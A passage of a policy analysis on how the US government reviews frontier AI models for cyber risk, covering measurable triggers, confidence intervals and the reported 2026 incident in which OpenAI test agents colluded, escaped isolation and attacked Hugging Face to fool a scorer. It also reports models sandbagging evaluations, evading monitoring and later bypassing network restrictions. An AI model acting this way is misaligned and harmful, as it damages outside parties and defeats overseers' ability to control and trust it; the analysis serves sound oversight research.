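The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August and briefed companies on it on 4 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order doesn't classify the framework, but an official told Axios that this didn't mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies that weren't briefed might have to decide, without seeing the terms, whether to opt in. Critics quoted in Nolan's (2026) *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* warned that officials might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

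In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right sent a letter asking the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models. Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still unreleased on 10 September, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, found the same on 13 October. It appears not to have been released since.

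Open-source developers may have missed the preview because the framework doesn't apply to them. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that the framework covers only closed models, and that presidential advisers had told companies the government would not, for now, ask for voluntary tests of open-weight ones. The order itself does not exempt open-weight models. If the article is right, the review leaves out the models for which testing before release matters most.

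The public also gets less information than it used to. In June, administration officials told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI and AISI still published their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July.

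### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. Tillipman, who wants a far more open system, accepts that developers who could see a benchmark's prompts, attack methods and scoring would game it almost immediately. Accidental exposure can also distort results, which is why OpenAI distrusted GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. Foreign intelligence services could also study the questions to learn which attacks the NSA worries about most.

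Developers want high scores on most benchmarks, but a developer facing a danger threshold has a reason to want a low one. If it knew the test questions, it could train a model to fail them while keeping the underlying skill. Models can also hide their ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected.

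These arguments justify hiding the questions and the detailed scoring, but not the kinds of capability covered, the time limits, the possible outcomes or the criteria for partners. The case for publishing the threshold is less clear, because a developer that knows it can aim just below it. If the developer does that by making the model worse at attacking networks, the threshold has served its purpose. The danger is that the developer lowers the model's score without reducing its ability, and hiding the questions protects against that better than hiding the threshold does.

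### A public screen beside a classified test

De Mooy proposes separating the question of which models the government examines from the question of how dangerous they are. A published screen would settle the first. It could be an amount of computing used in training, such as the 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in an earlier federal threshold, or a stated capability. A developer could check the screen before training finished. A model that crossed it would go to the classified tests, after which officials would choose from a fixed list of outcomes and give written reasons:

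- release
- release with conditions
- limited deployment
- a bounded delay to gather more evidence
- restriction under a named legal power

De Mooy cites export control as a precedent. For decades the government published limits, such as the length of encryption keys or the performance of computer hardware, while keeping its assessment methods secret. The comparison works better for computing power than for hacking ability. An engineer can look up the length of a key, but how well a model breaks into networks depends on the tools, time and number of attempts that testers allow.

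The screen doesn't have to be very accurate, because it only determines which models get tested. A false alarm leads to a few weeks of testing, but if the screen misses a dangerous model, nobody in government examines it before release. The government should therefore set a low threshold for testing, even though most of the models that meet it will turn out to be harmless. De Mooy also wants officials to look at changes made after training, since these can add abilities while using little extra computing. All this would require more testers than a high threshold would, and an overloaded testing office could itself cause delays.

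In Kaplow's terms, the plan would use a rule to determine which models are reviewed and a standard to decide what happens to them. Officials would keep considerable discretion, especially in choosing between conditions and a delay, but they would have to decide within a fixed period, explain their decision and defend it on appeal to another authority.

### What federal review did with GPT-6 Astra

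The first big test of the framework came within weeks. On 7 August, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI said it would test the model with government agencies and AI safety organisations. It released Astra on 3 September.

The administration reviewed Astra. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman called the review a "productive process" and noted that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." The public doesn't know what the reviewers tested or found, or whether the NSA director designated Astra a covered frontier model. The White House went through the framework with companies on 4 August, 30 days before the release, and three days later OpenAI was still describing the government's tests as a future step. Federal testers therefore probably had less than 30 days, unless they had started informally before the framework was ready.

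OpenAI presented the release as its own decision. In Astra's system card, it wrote that its Safety Advisory Group had made a recommendation informed by an internal report on the safeguards, and that the company's leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI had already paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and it said it had restarted a large training run for later versions only on 28 August.

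OpenAI called Astra the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed, but it limited access at first. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses would get the model first so that they could deal with vulnerabilities. Only a small group of testers initially received the most advanced cyber features. OpenAI acknowledged that this restriction would prevent some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

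Officials had treated GPT-5.6 more harshly two months earlier, keeping it in a limited preview for 13 days, although it was less capable than Astra. They may have had less reason to step in with Astra because its safeguards were stronger and OpenAI had already restricted the features most likely to worry them. They may also have examined Astra earlier in its development, as the framework was meant to allow, or they may have trusted OpenAI more by September.

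A rule that delayed every model above a certain capability level would have stopped Astra before GPT-5.6. Officials applying a standard that took safeguards into account could have cleared Astra and held back GPT-5.6, and officials with complete discretion could have done the same without giving a reason. Nobody outside the process can tell whether officials applied a standard or used their discretion without seeing the reasons for the decision.

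Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI set that bar itself, and another developer could set a lower one without violating the executive order.

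## How to write a trigger that can be measured

Nobody outside the US government can check whether officials applied the same threshold to GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, because they keep the threshold secret. Publishing it would help only if its wording were exact. Two people looking at the same test results should agree on whether a model has crossed the threshold, and both should know what happens next. To achieve that, a trigger has to specify seven things:

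- Quantity: what someone measures, such as the share of attempts in which a model takes over a test network.
- Test and budget: which network, which tools, how many attempts, and how much computing for each attempt.
- Level: the value of the quantity that matters.
- Certainty: how strong the evidence must be that the model's true performance is above that level.
- Measurer: who runs the test and announces the result.
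- Action: what must happen once the model crosses the level.
- Lapse: when the action ends, and when the trigger itself expires.

If a trigger leaves out any of these, someone has to decide the missing part later, case by case. Under Executive Order 14409, for example, officials decide the action this way.

Developers' own policies are often imprecise too. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, found that many rely on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant", and often don't specify whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert. A few are more exact. The AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold fall in what an expert attacker would pay to find new zero-days or break critical infrastructure. OpenAI suggested in an early version of its policy that a model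 might be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key tasks, but later dropped that number, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

Who measures a model matters because developers have a stake in the result. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) points out that food and drug companies aren't allowed to be the only judges of their products' safety. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) compares three ways to classify models. Developers can classify their own, which is quick but has no outside check. Legislators can fix a level in law, which has authority but is imprecise and slow to change. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, an independent testing body that applies published criteria.

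### Choosing what to measure

Governments want to act before a model causes harm, so a trigger has to measure something that predicts that harm. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show how to choose such a measure. They begin with an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In their example, a technical non-expert uses a model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. They then choose tasks that stand in for this skill, such as capture-the-flag puzzles, and decide whether to test the model alone or together with people. At each step, the developer has to show that what it tests is a good guide to the harm it wants to prevent.

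The table compares five quantities a trigger could use.

| Quantity | How early it gives warning | How easily developers can game it | How fast it dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (the amount of computation used in training) | Before training starts | Fairly easily, by adding ability after training or learning from another model's answers | Within a few years, as training becomes more efficient |
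| Success on hacking tests | After training, before release | Easily if they know the tasks, less so if they don't | Within months |
| Uplift in trials with people | Weeks or months after the model is ready | With difficulty, though small trials give noisy results | As fast as public tools improve |
| Failure of safeguards | Once the safeguards are finished | Fairly easily, by blocking only the jailbreaks in the test | With each new jailbreak or update |
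| Observed attacks | After the harm has begun | With difficulty, though victims and companies may not report attacks | Slowly |

Training compute gives the earliest warning but is the least reliable measure of danger. Toh and Jain rank it below benchmark scores, and benchmark scores below tests designed to find dangerous capabilities. They would use compute only as a minimum threshold, because its link to capability weakens as training methods improve.

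Trials with people come closest to measuring uplift, but they need a lot of participants. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a biological example. In Anthropic's trials, experts scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Evaluators then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anthropic published no confidence intervals for these small trials, so all these differences may be noise.

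Safeguard tests work only while the developer controls the model. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from an open-weight model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, with less than $200 of computing. Testers of an open-weight model therefore have to measure what it can do after someone has tried to remove its safeguards.

Observed attacks are the best evidence of harm, but they come late and the count is incomplete. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses in 2024. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The two figures cover different places and kinds of loss, but a trigger based on reported losses would still miss much of the harm.

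Hacking tests are the best basis for a trigger that applies before release, because they measure the relevant skill while the developer still controls the model. Governments can also use compute to help decide which models to test, safeguard results to decide how strict the action should be, and records of attacks to check whether the trigger was set at the right level.

### A common floor for all developers

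In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a minimum threshold for all frontier developers, using a test that outsiders could repeat. They were responding to inconsistency between developers' own policies. In April, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for cybersecurity and applied the safeguards its policy required. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on a simulated network used to test both models, but Anthropic had dropped the cyber category from its policy, so no cyber threshold applied. Anthropic chose to withhold the model from the public anyway. Without a common minimum, a developer with strict rules may also feel pressure to loosen them to keep up with rivals.

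Anterola and colleagues propose several rungs, because a model can get good at one kind of hacking before another. The rungs run from helping a person through a multi-step attack, to finding vulnerabilities alone, to breaking into hardened targets without help. Other researchers had already used groups of AI agents to find 203 confirmed zero-days in open-source software. Anterola and colleagues count that as reaching the rung for finding vulnerabilities but not the one for hardened targets.

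Only the lowest rung has an exact rule. It uses The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's small company network, and has four fixed elements:

- The model gets 100 million tokens for each attempt.
- The software around the model stays the same for every developer.
- The evaluators register the number of attempts before they start, so they can't keep going until they get the result they want.
- The developer must strengthen its safeguards if the lower bound of a confidence interval for the model's success rate is above zero.

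Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 per cent, so if a threshold doesn't specify a budget, a model could stay below it in testing but cross it with a larger budget. Fixing the budget makes results comparable, but a rich attacker can still spend more than the testers did.

The proposal also includes an estimate of how much harm a model would cause under different release conditions. The estimate applies much the same formula as the earlier example of novices and experts to ten kinds of attack. These are the estimates for a model as capable as Mythos Preview:

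| Release condition | Estimated extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with strong filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| Developer's staff only | under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves, describe the results as illustrations, and left out any benefit to defenders. The ranking is plausible, but the dollar figures are a poor basis for setting a level. About $50 billion of the $67.9 billion estimate comes from high-volume crime such as phishing and simple malware, and the estimate for a model that never completes the network test is still $49.9 billion. A model could therefore not set off the trigger and still exceed their $1 billion reference point about fifty times over. They justify the trigger by the fact that no model before 2026 had completed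 the network, rather than by these figures.

### What ten attempts can show

A model that succeeds in two of ten attempts may have a true success rate above or below 20 per cent, because luck affects the result. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives a range of rates that fit the result. Anterola and colleagues calculate it with the Clopper–Pearson method, which produces a range containing the true rate at least 95 per cent of the time. The lower bound is the success rate at which a result this good or better would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time. The upper bound is the rate at which a result this bad or worse would be equally rare.

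For one success in ten, the lower bound is the value of *p* that solves

*1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025*

which is about 0.3 per cent. For no successes, the upper bound solves *(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025*, which gives 31 per cent.

| Successes in ten attempts | 95% interval for the true rate | Is the lower bound above zero? | Is it above 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 31% | No | No |
| 1 | 0.3 to 45% | Yes | No |
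| 2 | 2.5 to 56% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 6.7 to 65% | Yes | Yes |

One lucky run is enough to meet the trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose, although they say they used the lower bound so that the result wouldn't depend on a single noisy attempt. A proof in MIT's *Confidence Intervals for the binomial parameter p* (2015) shows that the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is zero only when there are no successes, and that it rises with each one. Requiring a lower bound above zero is therefore the same as requiring at least one success. Their worked example has two successes in ten, and they don't discuss what happens with one.

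In July, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. If the test conditions matched those in the proposed rule, that one run would have triggered it.

The rule is still defensible, because a model that can't complete the attack would never trigger it. But it treats a model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time the same as one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The result also depends on the number of attempts, which acts as a hidden threshold. A model with a 1 per cent success rate has a 10 per cent chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts, and a 63 per cent chance in a hundred.

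Anterola and colleagues considered requiring the lower bound to exceed 5 per cent, but rejected this because they would have had to defend that particular number. Under that rule, a model would need three successes in ten attempts. The rule gives fewer false alarms but misses many capable models. The next table compares the two rules with a third, which also requires a lower bound above 5 per cent but uses 40 attempts and takes six successes to trigger.

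| Model's true success rate | Chance of at least 1 success in 10 | Chance of at least 3 in 10 | Chance of at least 6 in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 65% | 7% | 21% |
| 20% | 89% | 32% | 84% |
| 30% | 97% | 62% | 99% |

With ten attempts, the 5 per cent rule would miss a model with a 20 per cent success rate about two times in three. GPT-5.5's reported result rose from two successes in ten to three, which would have moved it from below the threshold to above it. Running more attempts is the best solution. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per attempt on Zero Energy, 40 attempts would cost less than $7,000.

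The trigger also has to name the formula for the interval, because the choice can change whether the trigger is met. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that the most common formula is unreliable for small tests, and recommends the Wilson method or a Bayesian one. *Ensemble confidence intervals for binomial proportions* (Park and Leemis, 2019) notes that Clopper–Pearson intervals are always wider than necessary, so they never overstate precision. For two successes in ten, the lower bound is 2.5 per cent with Clopper–Pearson but 5.7 per cent with Wilson, so a rule that requires a lower bound above 5 per cent would have applied to GPT-5.5 in April only with Wilson.

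### Why no successes doesn't mean safe

A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 31 per cent. If its true rate is 10 per cent, it has a 35 per cent chance of failing every time. Anterola and colleagues overlook this when they list the success rates of three models that scored zero as below 5 per cent. Two of those models had ten attempts each, so their true rates could be as high as 31 per cent. The third had fifteen, so its rate could be as high as 22 per cent. A model would have to fail 72 times in a row before a tester could report its success rate as below 5 per cent.

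Even 72 failures would be evidence only about that network and budget. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) notes that a problem a model has never solved may still have a small chance of being solved. It also cites coding tests in which the usual confidence interval was about twice as wide as needed for the problems in the test, but only about half as wide as needed for new problems. Similarly, repeating a network test tells us more about that network, but only tests on other networks show how the model would do elsewhere.

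### Estimating a probability of harm

Jackson and colleagues object to such yes-or-no cut-offs because they ignore everything except the test. They propose instead a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has several possible states, each with a probability, and arrows show which variables affect which. When new evidence changes one probability, the others change with it.

They illustrate it with phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get someone to reveal a password or open a harmful file. Their diagram shows how variables such as a model's writing ability and the quality of email filters affect the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. The inputs would come from model tests, crime statistics, studies of employees and expert opinion. In one experiment they cite, people clicked on 54 per cent of messages from an automated AI system, 54 per cent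 of those written by human experts and 12 per cent of ordinary phishing messages. The same study found that an AI model could detect 97 per cent of phishing messages with no false alarms, which would lower the estimate of risk.

Jackson and colleagues don't give a worked calculation, so the following numbers are invented, except for the two click rates. Suppose experts think there is a 30 per cent chance that a new model can write expert-quality phishing messages, and that filters let half of all such messages through. The chance that a message succeeds is then

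*0.5 × (0.3 × 0.54 + 0.7 × 0.12) = 12 per cent*

The model then passes a writing test that 80 per cent of expert-quality models pass and 20 per cent of others do. The chance that it is expert-quality rises to

*(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63 per cent*

and the chance that a message succeeds rises to 19 per cent. If better filters then let only a fifth of messages through, it falls to 8 per cent. A test of the model alone would not have changed when the filters improved, so the network gives a better picture of the danger.

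But the answer depends heavily on the experts' starting estimate. Suppose the trigger applies when the estimated chance of success exceeds 15 per cent. Before the filters improve, the estimate is 19 per cent, which would set off the trigger. If the experts had started with 10 per cent instead of 30, the same test result would give an estimate of 12 per cent, which would be too low to set it off.

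People also have to decide how much weight to give the experts' views against new data. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating each expert's estimate as if it came from a set number of observations. If an estimate of 30 per cent counts as ten observations, then 12 successes in 20 real tests raise it to 50 per cent. If it counts as 100 observations, the same tests raise it only to 35 per cent.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method turns test results into these probabilities, and that deciding how much risk is intolerable is "a societal, not statistical, challenge". They also warn that security companies may exaggerate the threats they sell protection against. A Bayesian network would therefore be more useful for choosing a trigger's level than for serving as the trigger. Officials could change one input at a time to learn which ones affect the estimated harm most, then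 base a simpler rule on those.

### Tests that become too easy

Hacking tests go out of date quickly. By July, models were scoring about 93 per cent on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, so Anterola and colleagues ruled it out for their threshold. They chose The Last Ones, a 32-step test, partly because the best models were completing only 22 steps on average. But that same month, the average for the leading US models reached 28.5.

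A trigger based on an easy test applies to nearly every new model, so it covers the dangerous ones but also many that add little to what attackers already have. The government should prepare a harder test in advance and define in the trigger when to switch to it, for example when three developers' models succeed in more than 80 per cent of attempts at the easier one. Switching also raises the level of capability at which the trigger applies, which could release some models from restrictions. The government should make that decision openly and not present it as a technical update.

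A warning level below the main trigger gives everyone more time to respond. Newman and colleagues describe how, in 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an "early warning alert threshold" set below the level Google considered critical. Google then sped up its work on safeguards.

### Low scores that hide real ability

A developer that wants a low score could train a model to fail tasks it recognises, or test it with poor software, which can affect the score a lot. In a public study, the best success rate on CyberGym, a test built from 1,507 real software flaws, was about 20 per cent. OpenAI reported 81.8 per cent for GPT-5.5 using its own software and a subset of the tasks. The newer model probably explains part of the difference, but a developer that could choose the software and the tasks could use them to get the score it wants.

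Keeping the tasks secret and replacing them regularly makes it harder to train models for them. An independent tester should also be free to improve the software around the model, as an attacker would. The common-floor proposal instead keeps this software fixed so that developers' results are comparable. A tester could run the model with both the fixed and the improved software and apply the trigger to the higher score.

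Models can also underperform without the developer intending it. Anterola and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.6 may have done worse in the biology trial because it recognised it was being tested. Testers can look for inconsistent scores, such as a model that is excellent at writing exploits but fails on easy networks, and can retrain the model briefly to see whether its score jumps. They should also treat a high score as stronger evidence than a low one, because a model can fail on purpose but can't take over a network without the ability to do so, unless it finds a flaw in the test or remembers the answer.

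### Levels that move with the market

Several developers compare a new model with the models and tools already available. Jackson and colleagues warn that this can make growing danger look acceptable, because each model adds only a little to the one before. Suppose a trigger applies to any model that scores more than 10 points above the best available model. Five releases that each add 8 points would raise the best score by 40 points without setting off the trigger.

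A fixed starting point avoids this. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, for example, compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. For a cyber trigger, the starting point could be what attackers achieved without AI, or a fixed success rate on a particular test.

How much harm a restriction would prevent still depends on which models are already available. The trigger can therefore include a fixed capability level that determines when a model needs attention, and a comparison with available models that determines whether a restriction is worthwhile.

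### A specimen trigger

The following trigger is an illustration of how the parts fit together. Its numbers are choices that a government would have to defend.

| Part | Specimen wording |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The share of attempts in which the model, without human help and with its safeguards off, takes full control of a simulated company network |
| Test and budget | Four secret networks about as hard as Zero Energy, with no planted path; ten attempts on each; up to $1,000 of computing per attempt at market rental prices |
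| Level | 5 per cent |
| Certainty | The lower bound of the two-sided 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval must be above the level, which takes at least 6 successes in 40 attempts |
| Measurer | A public testing institute, which may improve the software around the model, retrain the model to reveal hidden ability, and repeat a test it has reason to distrust; it publishes the number of successes within a week |
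| Action | With 1 to 5 successes, the institute warns the national cyber agency and tests the model again after any major update. With 6 or more, only vetted defenders may use the model for 45 days. A hosted version is exempt if the institute, using the best jailbreaks it can find, fails to take over a network in 72 attempts with the safeguards on |
| Lapse | The restriction ends after 45 days, or earlier if somebody publishes an open-weight model that also crosses the level. The trigger expires after a year unless the government renews it with new networks |

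At a 5 per cent success rate, an attacker who spends up to $1,000 on each attempt pays at most about $20,000 in computing, on average, for each network compromised. A government that considered attacks dangerous even at $100,000 per network could set the level at 1 per cent, but it would need more attempts to measure such a low rate.

The rule still leaves the institute to decide whether a new network is as hard as Zero Energy, when a result looks suspicious, and how thoroughly to search for jailbreaks. The institute could publish its reasons for each decision without revealing the tasks.

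Both Astra models took over Zero Energy in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro never did. If the other three networks gave similar results, the trigger would have applied only to the Astra models. OpenAI could still have released them to the public on time if their safeguards had held for 72 attempts. The trigger would not have covered the cheap tools behind the attacks that British officials described in November.

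## At what stage of a model's life a trigger should apply

The specimen trigger doesn't specify when the institute must test a model. Most US interventions of 2026 depended on a release. Executive Order 14409 counts its 30 days back from the date trusted partners get access, and the June letter to Anthropic restricted models that were already on sale. But developers run models for weeks or months before anyone outside the company can use them. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally attacked another company.

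### Five points at which a government could act

A government could intervene while a developer is training a model, when the developer's staff start testing or using it, when selected outsiders get access, when the public gets access, or when the developer publishes the weights. Not every model goes through all these stages. Some research models never leave the company, and developers don't publish the weights of closed models.

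| Stage | What people know by then | Harm already possible | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The computing used, and test scores from unfinished versions | A model with tools may get out of its test environment; thieves may steal the weights | It can stop the run and lock the weights away, but can't reverse an attack on somebody else |
| Internal use | What the finished model can do, if the developer tests it thoroughly | The same, plus misuse by staff, often with safeguards turned down | The same |
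| Limited release | What outside testers and the first users find | Misuse by a vetted user or through a stolen account | It can close accounts, but can't take back exploits or stolen data |
| General release | Which jailbreaks and misuses a large public discovers | Attacks by anyone who gets past the safeguards | It can switch the model off, but exploits and models trained on its answers remain |
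| Publication of weights | What people do with the model once they remove its safeguards | Attacks by anyone with enough hardware | Almost nothing |

As a model moves through these stages, there is more evidence about it but less control over it. A government would have had 27 days before Astra's release if it had acted on OpenAI's first warning about the model, but only two if it had waited for the confirmed Critical rating.

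Training and internal use overlap. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt tasks and rewards it for succeeding, so an unfinished model may already be running programs on real computers. A trigger for internal use should therefore cover any run in which a model can use tools, whether the developer calls it training, testing or work.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack with reduced safeguards. Most of the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began during training in May, when agents started leaving each other messages and found a way onto the internet. An internal team noticed some of this late that month, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't realise how significant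 it was. They fixed the faults they knew about, and the hacking tests resumed.

By 11 July agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. They took credentials and a limited amount of private data, and later gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the agents got in, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July.

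OpenAI invited METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI (2026) had first reported that the agents attacked to get the test's answers. METR found that they could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. The attack gained them nothing because it rested on the false assumption that the scorer would check their method.

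Many of the 898 tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. A developer can identify such tasks beforehand, so they are a useful warning sign.

METR's evidence has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it. METR wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

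### Which triggers would have applied

A trigger tied to public release would not have applied to the model that most of the attacking agents ran. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that 95 per cent of them ran an internal research model, which OpenAI said it had never intended to release. The others ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which federal officials had cleared for a broad launch on 7 July, the same week OpenAI started the tests. Their review concerned the launch and didn't stop OpenAI from running the model internally with fewer safeguards.

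Applying the same threshold earlier would also not have been enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, "irrespective of deployment plans". But OpenAI didn't place any model at that level until Astra, and the specimen trigger would not have covered GPT-5.6 Sol either.

The July runs were dangerous because they combined capable agents, reduced safeguards, very hard hacking tasks, a lot of computing power and weak isolation. A government could base a trigger on those conditions. An outside team would have to try to break out of the test environment before a developer ran hacking tests with reduced safeguards on any model above some moderate capability level. This trigger would have applied before the attack, though nobody can know whether the outside team would have found the gaps that the agents found.

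A trigger could also depend on an event. For example, if an agent reached the internet without permission, the developer would have to stop the run and report the access to the government within a few days. OpenAI dates the first such access to 26 May, 46 days before the agents got into Hugging Face. Staff had seen signs of it, so a reporting duty might have brought the problem to senior managers in time, but only if those staff had recognised what they were seeing.

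Others have proposed similar duties. METR wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Out of Bounds*, a summary of a CSIS paper, calls for mandatory reporting of breaches during testing and enforceable containment standards to keep models inside their test environments.

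### OpenAI's pauses and new controls

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every training or test run in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. This rule is itself a trigger, and it would have covered the July tests. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the run.

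The new controls failed within five weeks. On 20 September an agent in training got around the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI admitted that it had assumed in its safety case that the model couldn't reach the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

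OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, a change OpenAI announced on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment* and described in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack its own containment, and they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. Finding these gaps in a deliberate test is better than finding them in another incident, but they suggest that more may remain.

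OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central halt system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. In September it could have ended the run soon after the 15-minute alert, but in July it would have made little difference for the first eight days because nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop.

### Whether developers act in time

OpenAI acted on containment only after the harm had occurred. It admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted by Forlini. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) reports that by late September the company had acknowledged dozens more incidents, including attacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia. Kahn also reports that the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried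 to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

OpenAI did better with dangers it had already defined. It added monitoring for Astra once it suspected that the model was Critical, almost four weeks before release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards, although no law required this. The record suggests that a developer can act early when its own policy defines what to look for, and that OpenAI's policy had not adequately covered what models might do during testing.

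Other developers have had similar problems. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which Claude had reached other organisations' systems, according to the forum post *The perilous state of frontier AI*. That is about one run in 47,000, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that Anthropic's models had been given internet access by mistake, so they didn't break out of isolation.

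California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public and calls it a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes him calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". What OpenAI's staff saw in May partly supports that claim. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

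The lawsuit shows that a state can challenge how a company develops models even if it never releases them. But Bonta filed it four months after the attack, and any court order will come even later. The risk of being sued may make developers more careful, but a lawsuit is far too slow to stop a run that is going wrong.

### The case for oversight before release

Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Brennan Center for Justice), argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors". Richards and Arrington (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Just Security), argue for independent oversight, citing the escapes from test environments. The July attack supports both arguments because the people at risk were outside OpenAI and had no say in how it ran its tests.

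The rule *p × e × L > C* also favours acting early against this kind of accident. Restricting a released model often prevents little harm because attackers can switch to another one. When a developer's own agents escape its control, no attacker is looking for a substitute, so stopping the run prevents most of the harm it could still do. If nobody outside the company has access yet, defenders don't lose a tool.

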